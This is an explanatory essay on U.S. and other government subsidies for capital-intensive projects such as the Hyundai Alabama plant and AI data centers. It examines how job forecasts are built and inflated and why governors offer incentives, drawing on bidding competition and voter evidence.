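# Why governments subsidize automation infrastructure and present it as job creation

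## What are governments subsidizing, and what counts as a job?

Governments often subsidize large private projects such as car plants, chip factories and data centers. These subsidies, also called incentives, go to a particular firm or industry and may include tax relief, cash, land, roads, worker training or cheap power. In the United States, companies commonly invite several states to bid against one another. Officials usually defend the subsidies by pointing to jobs. *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) lists job creation among the stated goals of most such programs, along with local economic activity and higher wages. Some of the most expensive projects, especially data centers, need few people to operate them, and the AI systems inside data centers may do work that people are now paid to do.

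### Hyundai and Alabama

In April 2002 the South Korean carmaker Hyundai chose a site just south of Montgomery, Alabama, for its first American assembly plant. *Hyundai's $1B Plant Alabama Bound After 11th-Hour Bargaining* (Lyne, 2002) reported that the company planned to invest $1 billion and hire at least 2,000 people at about $40,000 a year. *The Political Economy of Subsidy-Giving* (Slattery, 2022) puts Alabama's subsidy package at about $230 million over ten years, or roughly $115,000 for each promised job.

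The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Hyundai Motor Manufacturing Alabama* breaks down the incentive package. Tax abatements, which cut a company's tax bill for a set number of years, came to $76.7 million. The state and local governments also spent $61.8 million on training workers, $55 million on buying and preparing the land, $29 million on roads and other transport, and $12.1 million on advertising and miscellaneous costs. Private companies hoping to do business with Hyundai contributed another $18.2 million. Tax relief made up less than a third of the total, and much of the rest never went to Hyundai as money. The trade magazine Site Selection describes a new bridge, new gas lines, and a widened country road that became Hyundai Boulevard.

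Even for this well-documented deal, the size of the subsidy depends on what is counted. The full list comes to $252.8 million. Without the private money it falls to $234.6 million, almost exactly the figure in Slattery's data. Lyne reported only $118.5 million, the package that Alabama had approved in March. These differences affect how the bids compare. The Encyclopedia of Alabama sets the $253 million beside the $123 million offered by Kentucky, the losing finalist, which makes Alabama look twice as generous. But Kentucky's $123 million covered only state tax incentives. Slattery adds $30 million in site improvements and a local offer that Kentucky never made public. Lyne compared the two state packages and called the bids virtually even on paper.

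### Forms and scale of subsidy

Hyundai's package contained most of the common forms of subsidy. A study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes these subsidies, also lists low-interest loans, loan guarantees, the right to issue tax-exempt bonds, lower utility rates and faster permits. Many deals also include a clawback, a term that lets the government take support back if the firm misses its targets.

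Among these subsidies, the job-creation tax credit links money to jobs most directly, because it pays a company for each job. In its 2008 deal with Tennessee, for example, Volkswagen qualified under state rules for $5,000 per job per year for 20 years. For the 2,000 jobs it promised, that comes to $200 million, the amount set aside for job and investment credits in the $558 million package. Any manufacturer of the same size could have claimed the credit, but officials granted the free land, road building and property tax abatements to Volkswagen at their discretion. *A New Panel Database on Business Incentives for Economic Development* (Bartik, 2017) found that job-creation credits and property tax abatements together made up over 70 percent of the cost of American incentives in 2015, and that job-creation credits alone accounted for two-thirds of the growth in cost since 1990.

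No single source covers everything that American states and cities spend in this way, so researchers have to estimate the total. Slattery and Zidar estimate $30 billion or more for 2014. They took the roughly $20 billion that states reported in their budgets and tax documents and scaled it up to account for local governments. Bartik estimates $45 billion for 2015. He used the rules of incentive programs in 33 states to simulate what new or expanding firms would receive if each claimed every incentive available to it. Firms do not always do that, which probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates. *The New York Times* published a much larger figure, $80 billion, in 2012, but Slattery and Zidar point out that it counted some deals twice and included tax exemptions available to existing companies and even individuals.

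The Upjohn Institute, the Michigan research center where Bartik works, puts the newest total at $77 billion in 2023–24, up from $58 billion in 2014–15 after adjusting for inflation. (The $58 billion appears to be the old $45 billion in newer prices.) Most of that rise reflects a bigger economy. As a share of the economy, incentives grew by about 8 percent. But the largest deals got bigger, and at least eight passed $1 billion in 2022. The federal government now offers incentives too, mainly to chipmakers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided tens of billions of dollars in grants and loans and a 25 percent tax credit on investment in chip plants. In 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for plant and equipment entering service from 2026 on.

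Data centers are mostly subsidized through an exemption from sales tax on the equipment they buy. In Illinois, the exemption covers servers, storage, cooling, electrical systems, software and building materials for up to 20 years (Hong, 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*). AI hardware can wear out in as little as three years, and a $5 billion data center could easily spend over $1 billion a year on equipment, so the tax relief continues long after the building opens. The exemption grows with spending on equipment, whereas a job-creation credit grows with the number of employees, so an operator that replaces its servers with costlier ones gets a larger subsidy without hiring anyone.

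This helps explain how badly states have misjudged the cost. *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the Texas exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, and at least $1.3 billion this year. Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (April 2025) put the combined cost in ten states at about $3.1 billion a year. By mid-2026, Georgia, Virginia, Ohio and Texas alone were reporting or projecting a total of about $7.4 billion, according to AutoInformed's summary of figures from Good Jobs First, a watchdog group critical of these subsidies. That total is rough because the states use different years and some treat local taxes differently. Fourteen other states with such exemptions publish no comprehensive figure. Subsidies for single projects have grown too. Good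 Jobs First estimates the support for one Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $8.2 billion over several decades (Fortune, 2026), about 35 times the Hyundai package before adjusting for inflation.

Some tax specialists deny that these exemptions are subsidies. Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, written for the National Taxpayers Union, starts from the principle, which economists broadly accept, that a sales tax should fall on final consumers and not on business inputs. A tax on a machine raises the price of what it makes, and the customer then pays sales tax on that higher price. For this reason, 46 states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. For data centers the number is 38, and only two of those exempt every data center by right. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, likewise argues that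 a generally available exemption for business inputs makes the tax code more neutral.

As tax theory this seems right, and it means the headline losses overstate how much special favor data centers receive compared with factories. But it doesn't fit well with how states grant the exemption. Most attach conditions, such as a minimum investment and sometimes a minimum number of jobs, and Walczak notes the political appeal of signed agreements that let officials point to investments they have secured. Ordinary tax treatment wouldn't need jobs to justify it, but when officials defend the exemption by the jobs it brings, it is fair to ask how many jobs it creates.

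### Two senses of "automation infrastructure"

People use "automation infrastructure" to mean a capital-intensive facility, which needs few workers relative to its cost, or a labor-replacing facility, whose output may do work that people elsewhere would otherwise be paid to do.

Investment per job is a better measure of capital intensity than the number of robots in a plant. Hyundai's welding and painting shops in Montgomery are fully automated and use more than 400 industrial robots, yet the plant employs about 3,000 people. Hyundai's original plan came to $500,000 of investment per promised job. Virginia, the largest data center market, asks an operator for at least $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs, or $3 million per job at those minimums. Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) says that AI facilities create a small fraction of the permanent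 jobs that traditional factories do.

A facility can be capital-intensive without replacing anyone's labor. A data center that streams films employs as few people as one that runs AI agents answering customer calls, but only the second competes with call-center staff. A factory with thousands of employees may build robots that replace warehouse workers in another state. The same servers often do both work that replaces labor and work that doesn't. Walczak describes a grocery chain whose tills, stock counts, coupons and payroll all run through data centers. Clerks used to do some of this by hand, and the rest wasn't done at all.

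Arguments about data centers often confuse the number of people a facility employs with the effect its computing has on jobs in other places. Critics can fairly complain that a subsidy creates few local jobs when a billion-dollar building has fifty employees, but that doesn't show that anyone has lost work. Likewise, a county can count everyone who works on site without learning how the computing affects employment elsewhere.

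### Ways of counting jobs

When Alabama's governor, Don Siegelman, announced the Hyundai plant in 2002, he joked about how to pronounce the company's name and added that "however you say it, it means thousands and thousands of new jobs." The number of jobs depends on the measure used.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construction jobs | Temporary work building a facility | The crews who built Hyundai's plant before production began in 2005 |
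| Permanent jobs | Continuing work running it | The roughly 3,000 people Hyundai employs there |
| Job-years | One person employed full time for one year | 500 builders on site for two years make 1,000 job-years |
| Direct jobs | Jobs at the project itself | The 2,000 that Hyundai promised |
| Indirect jobs | Jobs at the project's suppliers | Workers at a nearby factory that makes car parts for Hyundai |
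| Induced jobs | Jobs that come from the spending of direct and indirect workers | A cook at a diner where plant workers eat |
| Gross jobs | All the jobs tied to a project | 2,000 hires at a new plant |
| Net jobs | The change in total employment after subtracting losses elsewhere | 1,400, if other firms lose 600 workers to the plant and never replace them |

Job-years are misleading because they are easy to mistake for jobs. Fifty technicians who run a data center for 20 years account for 1,000 job-years, the same total as the 500 builders in the table, whose contracts last two years. States sometimes pay for temporary jobs on purpose. Illinois, for example, gives data center developers an income tax credit worth 20 percent of construction workers' wages.

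Indirect and induced jobs can far outnumber direct ones, but their totals are modeled rather than counted from payrolls. Before the Hyundai plant existed, officials expected about 4,000 more jobs in the surrounding area, according to the Troy Messenger's *State discusses Hyundai incentives*. In 2011, researchers at Auburn University estimated 7,000 jobs at direct suppliers and as many as 34,000 across the state, or about eleven for each person now at the plant.

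Confusing one measure of jobs with another can make a deal look like a success or a failure. Tennessee's economic development department forecast that Volkswagen's plant would help create 14,000 direct, indirect and induced jobs. The Cato Institute's study finds a large shortfall by comparing that forecast with the roughly 2,750 auto jobs that Chattanooga's county gained, but those are jobs in only one industry. They compare well with the 2,000 direct jobs that Volkswagen had promised. The forecast should be tested against total employment in the county, on which Slattery and Zidar could detect no clear effect. The state's forecast therefore remains unsupported, but for a different reason from the one Cato gives.

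How many gross jobs count as net new jobs depends on the area measured. A worker who moves from Ohio to take a job in Montgomery adds one to Alabama's total but may add nothing to the country's. The Upjohn Institute estimates that in a typical local labor market, a fifth of new jobs raise employment among residents who were out of work, while the rest draw in newcomers. At that ratio, 2,000 new jobs would put about 400 more residents into work.

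Anyone who defends a subsidy as job creation therefore claims that the jobs arrive, that the subsidy causes them, and that they outnumber the jobs the project displaces. Hyundai's jobs arrived, and the plant now employs 50 percent more people than the company promised. The subsidy's role is less clear. The Encyclopedia of Alabama calls it a key factor, and Hyundai's chief executive praised the state's tax benefits, but he also complained that Kentucky had failed to secure all the land. Kentucky's governor said that money was not what had divided the two sides. Cars built in Montgomery also compete with cars from other plants, and an Alabama job count would not show any jobs lost at those plants.

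## How are job forecasts produced?

Forecasters usually use an input-output model to turn a project's budget into a job total. The model is a table of what each industry buys from the others and how many people each industry employs per dollar of sales. University economists in Georgia, Nebraska and Virginia have used IMPLAN, a commercial version that covers the United States county by county.

### From a budget to a job total

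The calculation comes down to one multiplication:

Total jobs = project spending × local share × direct jobs per dollar × multiplier

The local share is the part of the budget that goes to businesses and workers in the area. The multiplier is the ratio of total jobs to direct jobs, where the total includes indirect and induced jobs.

For example, Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors, estimated that data center construction in Georgia would total $3.3 billion in 2025. They counted little of the money spent on servers, because most servers come from overseas and add little to the state's economy beyond shipping and setup. Economists call such spending leakage. At 4.75 direct jobs per $1 million of construction, they calculated 15,809 direct jobs. They then added 4,954 indirect jobs at suppliers and 7,587 jobs supported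 by household spending, for a total of 28,350 and a multiplier of about 1.8.

The model estimates indirect jobs by following money through rounds of purchases. Suppose that for every dollar of sales, an area's businesses buy 25 cents of goods and services from one another. A new dollar of sales then leads to 25 cents of further sales, then about 6 cents, then less than 2, and the total, including the first dollar, is 1/(1 − 0.25), or about $1.33. With many industries, a table A of these purchase shares replaces the 25 cents, and total output becomes x = (I − A)⁻¹f, where f lists the new spending in each industry and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Forecasters multiply each industry's output by its jobs per dollar of output to get the number of jobs. To include induced jobs, they treat households as another industry, which sells labor and buys goods such as groceries.

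Small changes in these inputs can change a forecast a lot, and the local share is probably the easiest to get wrong. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 report by the state legislature's audit commission, found that construction makes up about 20 percent of data center companies' investment. Another 68 percent goes to computing and mechanical equipment, mostly from outside the state. A forecast for a proposed center in Georgia, Columbus State University's *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development*, assumed a construction share of 25 percent. But the University of Nebraska–Lincoln Bureau of Business Research's *Economic and Fiscal Impacts of Sarpy County Data Centers* (2019) counted $2.1 billion of a $4.05 billion investment, or 53 percent, as local, drawing partly on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey. Some of that difference may be real, since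 newer centers hold more expensive servers. Using Virginia's 20 percent would shrink the Nebraska construction forecast by more than half.

A forecast also depends on the area it covers. In the Nebraska forecast, each dollar of construction spending led to another 34 cents of sales in the county, 49 cents in the Omaha area and 53 cents across the state. The multiplier is higher for a larger area because less of the spending leaks out. A larger area also makes it more likely that the project's workers left other jobs there, and the multiplier isn't adjusted for that.

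Forecasts for the three states have nearly the same multiplier for construction but very different ones for operations.

| Forecast | Direct jobs | Total jobs | Total per direct job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, Nebraska (job-years, four centers) | 9,627 | 16,551 | 1.7 |
| Construction, Virginia (yearly average) | 35,000 | 59,000 | 1.7 |
| Construction, Georgia (2025) | 15,809 | 28,350 | 1.8 |
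| Operations, Nebraska | 430 | 1,899 | 4.4 |
| Operations, Virginia | 4,400 | 15,000 | 3.4 |
| Operations, Georgia | 1,873 | 5,471 | 2.9 |

A high multiplier for operations mostly reflects how few people work in the building. The Nebraska centers' expected operating costs were about $706,000 a year per employee, against $382,000 in Georgia. For each million dollars of operating spending, the two forecasts add almost the same number of outside jobs, 4.8 and 5.0 (in prices several years apart). If the Nebraska operators ran their centers with half the staff and the same power bill, the multiplier would rise sharply without adding any jobs. Virginia's ratio is high partly because the direct count leaves out contractors who work at the centers full time. Including them brings the workforce to over 8,000 in fiscal 2023, which would lower the ratio to about two.

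### The assumptions

The multiplication gives the change in total employment only under strict conditions. Idle workers with the right skills must be available. The project must not take staff from other employers, or bid up wages, land prices or electricity prices so that other businesses shrink. The ratios must also stay fixed, so that the fiftieth data center needs as many workers and local suppliers per dollar as the first. The economist Michael Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, describes the labor assumption as a perfectly elastic labor market, in which employers can hire any number of people at the going wage.

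This can be far from true, as Virginia's building trades show. A construction supplier and contractor told JLARC that data centers made up a third to a half of its current projects and nearly two-thirds of its backlog. With trades that busy, an electrician who wires a data center might well have wired a school or an apartment block otherwise. The supply of workers does grow, but slowly. One electricians' union in Northern Virginia expanded its apprentice classes from 300 people to 500 over several years.

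Other methods relax these assumptions. Dynamic models let wages and prices adjust, and event studies compare employment before and after a project arrives. Both typically find smaller net effects than input-output models do, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

### Jobs and job-years

Even without a multiplier, forecasters can reach very different job totals for the same project depending on how they handle time. Suppose 1,500 builders work on a data center for 18 months, and 50 people then run it for 20 years. These inputs are illustrative but come from the range in JLARC's audit. Industry representatives told the auditors that about 1,500 workers are on site at the peak of construction, that a building takes 12 to 18 months, and that a typical 250,000-square-foot center has about 50 full-time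 workers, half of them contractors.

The 1,500 builders work for 1.5 years, which is 2,250 job-years, and the 50 permanent staff work for 20 years, which is 1,000. The total in a press release can be 1,550 jobs, the sum of the two headcounts, although most of the builders will have left before the permanent staff start. Spread over 20 years, the 3,250 job-years average about 160 jobs a year, but the project employs only 50 people after the builders leave.

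Even the yearly average of 160 jobs is too high, because 1,500 is the peak size of the construction crew. If the crew averaged half that, construction would supply 1,125 job-years and the yearly average would fall to about 106. Multipliers, by contrast, raise the count. With Georgia's ratios, the headline figure of 1,550 jobs becomes about 2,800 jobs "supported" by a building that employs 50 people.

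The number of construction jobs announced also depends on the schedule. Columbus State University estimated that $1.3 billion of construction spread over three years would support about 3,207 jobs in each year. Over five years, the same ratios give about 1,900 jobs a year. Both schedules total roughly 9,600 job-years, but the shorter one gives a larger annual figure to announce.

### Forecasts for Nebraska and Brazil

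Eric Thompson, the director of the Nebraska bureau, prepared its forecast for Sarpy County's economic development corporation. It covered four data centers near Omaha, the largest a Facebook site of 2.6 million square feet still under construction. Thompson estimated that building all four would take 14,219 job-years in the county, 9,583 of them direct. Running them would take 430 people, and the multipliers raised that to 1,203 jobs in the county and 1,899 in the state. He left out three other centers that serve a more local market, whose customers would probably have spent the money nearby anyway.

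One of Thompson's inputs was less sound. When industry averages implied fewer than 30 permanent workers at a center, he entered 30 because Nebraska's incentive rules require at least that many. His job forecast for those centers was therefore the minimum needed to qualify for the subsidy.

Thompson estimated that a wind farm in Dixon County, which would supply the Facebook site with power, would create 154 job-years of construction work over several years and 37 operating jobs. Hicks cites this report for these figures but mistakes them for the forecast of construction and operating jobs at a single data center. They roughly matched his own estimates from Texas, and he took the match as a sign that careful input-output models measure gross job flows well. The real forecast for the data centers was far larger, so the match is not evidence that the models are accurate.

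FGV Projetos (2026), the consulting arm of Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation, made a similar forecast for a 100-megawatt AI data center. According to Santos Filho's *Data Centers* (2026), it forecast that an investment of about R$25 billion would generate about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and deployment, and then sustain about 1,860 permanent positions. Two companies, Norgás and Scala Data Centers, which builds and runs data centers, commissioned the study. Scala's page for it, *Potential Socioeconomic Impacts Study*, describes the study as a partnership.

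Both Brazilian numbers need an explanation of what they count. The 12,560 has no unit of time, so it could mean 12,560 people working for six months or for two years. If Brazilian centers need about as many staff as Virginian ones, the 1,860 is too large to count only people on site. Several buildings with 50 workers each would employ only a few hundred people, so most of the 1,860 would have to work for suppliers or in businesses further away.

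A forecast can be sound even if its sponsor has a stake in the result. The independent analysis that JLARC commissioned used the same software as the industry's studies. But forecasters have a lot of discretion. Justice and Shepherd describe a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation that attributes about 95,200 jobs in Ohio in 2024 to data centers. JLARC's figure for Virginia, a larger market, was an average of 74,000 jobs a year for fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Growth since then may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

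### Georgia's correction

On Christmas Eve 2025, Georgia's Department of Audits and Accounts published a summary of Justice and Shepherd's study. According to GPB (2026), the auditors wrote that the state had given up $474 million in taxes over the fiscal year, and that data centers had created 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 in operations. The first coverage was favorable, judging by WABE's headline, *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

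In January the auditors replaced those numbers. The revised summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), attributes 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs to the tax exemption. The estimated value that construction added to the state's economy fell from $3.4 billion to $1.0 billion, and the estimate for operations fell from $823 million to $247 million.

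Each new figure is 30 percent of the old one, which matches Justice and Shepherd's estimate of the but-for rate, the share of data center activity that would not have come without the exemption. The first summary had credited the exemption with every data center job in the state, including the 70 percent that the researchers thought would have come anyway. Department staff told WSB-TV (2026) that they had made a calculation error in the summary and that the university's study was correct.

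The correction also caused confusion. The 28,350 jobs in the university's study are all those tied to data center construction in Georgia in 2025, and the researchers attribute 8,505 of them to the exemption. GPB reported that data centers had "actually produced" 8,505 construction jobs and noted that the study's table still showed the old numbers, but the table didn't need correcting. WSB-TV described the $474 million as tax revenue that data centers had brought in, when it was revenue the state had waived.

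The corrected total is still a gross count, with nothing subtracted for workers who left other employers or for what the state could have done with the money. Justice and Shepherd estimated the second effect separately by running the same model on the assumption that Georgia had collected the $474 million and spent it on its usual mix of schools, health care and other services. They found that this spending would have supported about 10,400 jobs, compared with the corrected total of 10,146 for the exemption. The data center jobs pay more, with about $774 million in labor income compared with $498 million for the public spending. But most of them are in construction or depend on it, so they last only while companies keep building.

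### Gross activity and the jobs that computing makes possible

The best defense of these models is that they measure gross activity, which is often worth knowing. A county expecting a large project needs to plan for the electricians, hotel rooms and school places it will require, and whether the electricians were previously out of work makes little difference to that planning. Columbus State University used its forecast this way, pairing IMPLAN with a second tool to check whether the region could supply enough workers. Hicks thinks that job creation cannot justify fiscal incentives for data centers, but he accepts that careful input-output models estimate gross flows accurately.

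This defense seems fair as long as the forecaster labels the result as gross and separates construction jobs from operations jobs. It fails when an official compares the total with the cost of a subsidy, because that comparison only makes sense if the subsidy caused the jobs. The Georgia auditors made this mistake even though the study they were summarizing included the right but-for rate.

Some defenders of data centers say instead that job forecasts count too few jobs. Santos Filho argues that a data center's main function is to provide computing for the rest of the economy, and that people should also judge it by the jobs this computing makes possible in software companies, banks, hospitals and universities. An input-output forecast misses these jobs because it traces a project's purchases back to suppliers but does not follow its services forward to customers.

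The argument is reasonable but hard to test. The customers may be anywhere in the country or abroad, so researchers have no obvious place to look for the extra jobs and no similar place without them for comparison. Most customers could also rent computing from another data center, so researchers need to estimate how many jobs would disappear if this one didn't exist. That number may be close to zero when capacity is plentiful and large when it is scarce. Operators seldom publish what their servers are used for. Some of the computing also replaces labor, so it is uncertain whether the overall effect is to add or remove jobs.

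If the jobs do exist, they are a better argument for national than for local support. Santos Filho himself writes that the benefits don't necessarily concentrate near the facility, so a county that gives up tax revenue to host a data center may get no more of these jobs than one that gives up nothing.

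## Why do officials pay for these projects and present them as job creation?

Officials keep granting these subsidies even where, as in Georgia, ordinary public spending might support about as many jobs. There are several possible explanations. States may be bidding against one another for projects, and any state that stopped alone would risk losing them. Governors may want votes, or may be answering to the firms, unions and donors that gain from a project. Officials may sincerely believe that a large plant will help the local economy. Many state constitutions also forbid gifts to private companies, so a government that wants to pay one needs a public purpose, and courts accept employment as one.

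More than one of these explanations can be true of the same deal, but they predict different behavior. A governor worried only about losing a plant to another state should bid as much in her last term as in her first, while one who wants votes should bid more when she can run again.

### Competition between places

Suppose a carmaker will build one plant in either State A or State B, which suit it equally well. The plant is worth $100 million to the state that gets it, and each state can offer a $40 million subsidy or nothing. If the offers are equal, the carmaker tosses a coin. The table gives each state's expected gain in millions of dollars, with State A's first.

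| | State B offers nothing | State B offers $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| State A offers nothing | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| State A offers $40 million | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

A gains more by offering the subsidy whatever B does. If B offers nothing, A gains $60 million instead of $50 million, and if B also bids, A gains $30 million instead of nothing. B faces the same choice, so both offer, and each can expect $30 million when each could have expected $50 million if neither had offered. The carmaker still builds one plant, but it now receives $40 million from the winning state. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two accomplices who each confess although both would have served less time by keeping quiet. The states do even worse if they can raise their bids. An offer of $41 million beats one of $40 million, so each state has a reason to outbid the other until the subsidy approaches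 $100 million and winning is worth almost nothing.

The border between Kansas and Missouri runs through the Kansas City metropolitan area, and the two states spent years paying companies to cross it. *Incentives to Pander* (2018), by the political scientists Jensen and Malesky, counted 67 companies that received a total of $312 million between 2010 and 2012 to stay in one state or move to the other. The restaurant chain Applebee's moved its headquarters and 390 jobs from Kansas to Missouri in 2011 after receiving $12.9 million. It had cut those jobs to 90 by the time it left in 2015 for Glendale, California, which offered it no incentive. Local business leaders asked both governors to stop the payments, but the states did not agree to a truce until 2019.

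Most states are less alike than the two halves of Kansas City. A region with few jobs may value a plant more than a prosperous region does, and a subsidy lets it outbid places that would otherwise suit the firm better. Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, models the contest as an English auction, the kind that auction houses hold for paintings, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. The winner has to pay just enough to make the firm indifferent between the two finalists:

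Winning subsidy = runner-up's offer + firm's profit at the runner-up's site − firm's profit at the winner's site

Suppose a firm would earn $500 million at the winner's site and $470 million at the runner-up's. If the runner-up stops bidding at $150 million, the winner needs to offer $120 million. The firm doesn't necessarily go to the highest bidder, and a state where it would earn less has to offer more. Slattery estimates that a state that raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point needs to offer another $11 million to attract an average manufacturer.

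In her summary of the research for Microeconomic Insights, Slattery reports that states paid firms more than $40 billion in about 400 deals from 2002 to 2017, but the bidding raised the plants' value to the states by only about $13 billion. The states as a group would have been better off with a ban on these subsidies. But total welfare, which includes firms' profits, would have been about 4 percent lower because fewer plants would have gone to the places that valued them most.

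That 4 percent may be too high. Firms hire site selection consultants to run these contests, and subtracting a conservative estimate of their fees cuts the benefit of competition from 4.3 percent to 1.2 percent. The model also bases a plant's value to a state on how much the state was willing to bid, so anything extra a governor bid to win votes counts as a benefit to the state.

A truce would be hard to keep in any case. Slattery estimates that without subsidies, many states in the Midwest and South would lose most of the firms they had attracted, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia would keep all of theirs or gain more. The states that would lose firms have a reason to reject a ban, unlike the two states in the table above, which would both accept one.

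Jensen and Malesky doubt that competition between governments is the main explanation. In 1999 the British government approved £152 million for BMW, which was threatening to move production at its Rover subsidiary to Hungary. Jensen and Malesky found no evidence that Rover had even contacted the Hungarian government. They argue that a government that was only trying to match a rival's bid would have checked that the bid existed. Britain had paid Chrysler £162.5 million after a similar threat in 1975, and Chrysler sold its British business two years later. BMW announced in early 2000 that it was giving up Rover.

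This seems a little strong. Firms have an incentive to exaggerate their other offers, and a government often can't see those offers, so paying could be a reasonable gamble.

Term limits give a better test because they change a governor's career without changing what rival states will bid. In a 2022 study, Slattery found that governors who could run for re-election gave subsidies about 20 percent larger than governors who couldn't, for firms that promised similar jobs and investment. They were also 24 percent more likely to give a subsidy in any year, so votes seem to matter. But term-limited governors still signed about a third of the deals in her data, worth an average of about $127 million, compared with $143 million for the others. Something other than their own re-election must explain most of that spending, and competition between states is an obvious candidate.

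### Votes

In Slattery's model, the most a state should pay for a plant is B, the plant's net benefit to the state. A governor facing re-election will pay up to B + E, where E is what the extra votes are worth to the governor. If E is greater than zero, the governor will keep bidding past what the plant is worth to the public. Researchers have looked for evidence of E in surveys and election returns.

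*Pass the Bucks* (Jensen, Malesky and colleagues, 2014) reports a national online survey from October 2009 that asked 1,974 people one question about a contest between their state and several others for a factory that would create 1,000 jobs. The researchers randomly varied whether the state, with the governor's support, had offered a larger tax package than its competitors, and whether it got the factory. People then chose one of five answers, from "much more likely" to "much less likely" to vote for the governor, with no change in the middle. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference between the four groups should come from these two facts and not from the kind of people in each group.

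The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how much a larger offer raised the share of people who were slightly or much more likely to vote for the governor.

| | All respondents | Independents |
|---|---|---|
| State lost the factory | +5.2 points | +10.7 points |
| State won the factory | +0.3 points | +5.7 points |

Winning the factory affected the governor's support much more than the size of the offer did. Support rose from 14.5 percent to 35 percent when the state won, even if it had offered no more than its competitors. Once the factory was coming, a larger subsidy added only 0.3 points among voters as a whole, which could easily be chance. The subsidy helped when the state lost, because the governor could show that she had tried. The researchers had expected governors to gain both by claiming credit for good news and by avoiding blame for bad news, but the results support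 blame avoidance much more clearly.

A generous offer therefore carries little political risk for a governor. If the firm comes, she can announce the jobs, and if it doesn't, voters partly forgive her. Jensen and Malesky call making the offer a dominant strategy because it benefits her whatever the firm decides. Her situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that she does better by bidding even if no rival state exists.

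The 10.7 points for independents come from a group of only 453 people, including independents who lean toward a party. In the raw answers, a larger losing offer increased favorable responses from this group by only about 2 points. The bigger change was among voters with negative views, 19 percent of whom moved to neutral. Democrats and Republicans barely responded to the size of the offer. Only governors with approval ratings below 50 percent gained reliably from a losing offer, but the researchers hadn't planned that test in advance and treat it as speculative. The experiment also used an imaginary factory, so it measures what people say they would do.

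Slattery compared election returns in counties that won a subsidized project with returns in counties in the same state that had been runners-up for a similar one. For example, Montgomery County, Alabama, won a Hyundai plant in 2002, while Lee County, also in Alabama, had been the runner-up for a Nissan plant that went to Mississippi. Between the elections of 1998 and 2002, Governor Siegelman's share of the vote fell by 7.6 percentage points in Montgomery and by 18.8 in Lee. Many other things could explain the gap between one pair of counties, but Slattery made the same comparison across about 140 winning counties and a similar number of runners-up.

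Incumbent governors gained 2 to 3 percentage points of the vote in counties that won a plant, compared with runner-up counties. Runners-up make a good comparison because firms had found them attractive and the governor had made an effort there too. Slattery found no sign that governors steer plants toward counties where they need votes, probably because the firm usually picks the site before it calls the governor. Three points is about 4,800 votes in an average winning county. Siegelman lost the 2002 election by about 3,000 votes statewide, so a gain of that size could decide a close race, though it wasn't enough for him to win.

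Slattery found that governors gained 3.6 points from deals they announced in the election year, compared with about 1.8 points from deals early in the term. If voters were rewarding actual jobs, the early deals should have helped more, because those plants had time to open and hire. The gain also had no clear link to the number of jobs the firm promised. She concludes that governors benefit from the announcement, before the firm has hired anyone.

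The timing result is weaker than the overall one. Her estimates for the four years of a term are 2.0, 1.9, 1.2 and 3.6 points, each with a margin of error of about two points either way and based on 20 to 39 winning counties. If voters forgot older deals, the third-year estimate should have been higher than the first. The election-year estimate is the highest, but its difference from the earlier years could be chance. She also detected no link to job numbers, though a modest one could exist. There is good evidence that subsidies win votes, but only suggestive evidence of why.

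### Why the job number is the message

Slattery collected newspaper articles on each deal and found that governors gained nothing from deals with no coverage. They also gained nothing from the deals with the most coverage, perhaps because controversy attracts reporters. The most heavily reported project in her data, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn's plant in Wisconsin, was the subject of a long national argument. Governors did best with moderate, favorable coverage. Most coverage was favorable, and words about benefits, such as "jobs," "wages" and "investment," appeared about seven times as often as words about costs, such as "subsidy," "giveaway" and "tax break."

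She then surveyed 4,300 voters in five states with recent deals. In the county that got the project, about half could pick the company's name from a list of four, compared with about a fifth elsewhere, which is roughly what guessing would produce. More than 10 percent of people in the winning county knew how many jobs the company had promised, but fewer than 5 percent knew the size of the subsidy. People chose from four ranges for jobs and five for the subsidy, so a guess was slightly more likely to be right about jobs. Among those who knew the company, 60 percent had learned of the project from local news and fewer than 2 percent from a political campaign.

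The form of the subsidy widens this gap. The jobs arrive in one county, and the governor can announce them as a single number. Most of the cost is tax revenue that the state will not collect over the next ten years or more, so no budget line rises when the deal is announced, and taxpayers across the state share the loss. Slattery estimates that a governor pays about $770 in immediate public money for each additional vote, or almost $8,000 over the full ten years. Studies of campaign spending estimate a cost of $130 to $390 per vote, but candidates have to raise that money, while the state funds the subsidy.

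Governors mention the jobs in their advertising. In May 2002 a commercial for Governor Siegelman of Alabama ran 525 times across the state. It named Honda, Mercedes, Toyota and Hyundai, and credited him with more than 68,000 new jobs. In Slattery's data, 46 percent of the advertisements from governors who had won a deal mentioned job creation, compared with 29 percent for governors who hadn't been finalists for one. Some of that difference must come from the economy, since the winners also faced higher unemployment.

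If the size of the job promise doesn't matter to voters, a data center with 50 permanent staff might help a governor as much as a car plant with 2,000. The evidence for this is thin. Most of the effect Slattery found comes from manufacturing, where the gain was 2.6 points. The 1.5-point gain for service firms could be due to chance, and her data end in 2017, before data centers became controversial.

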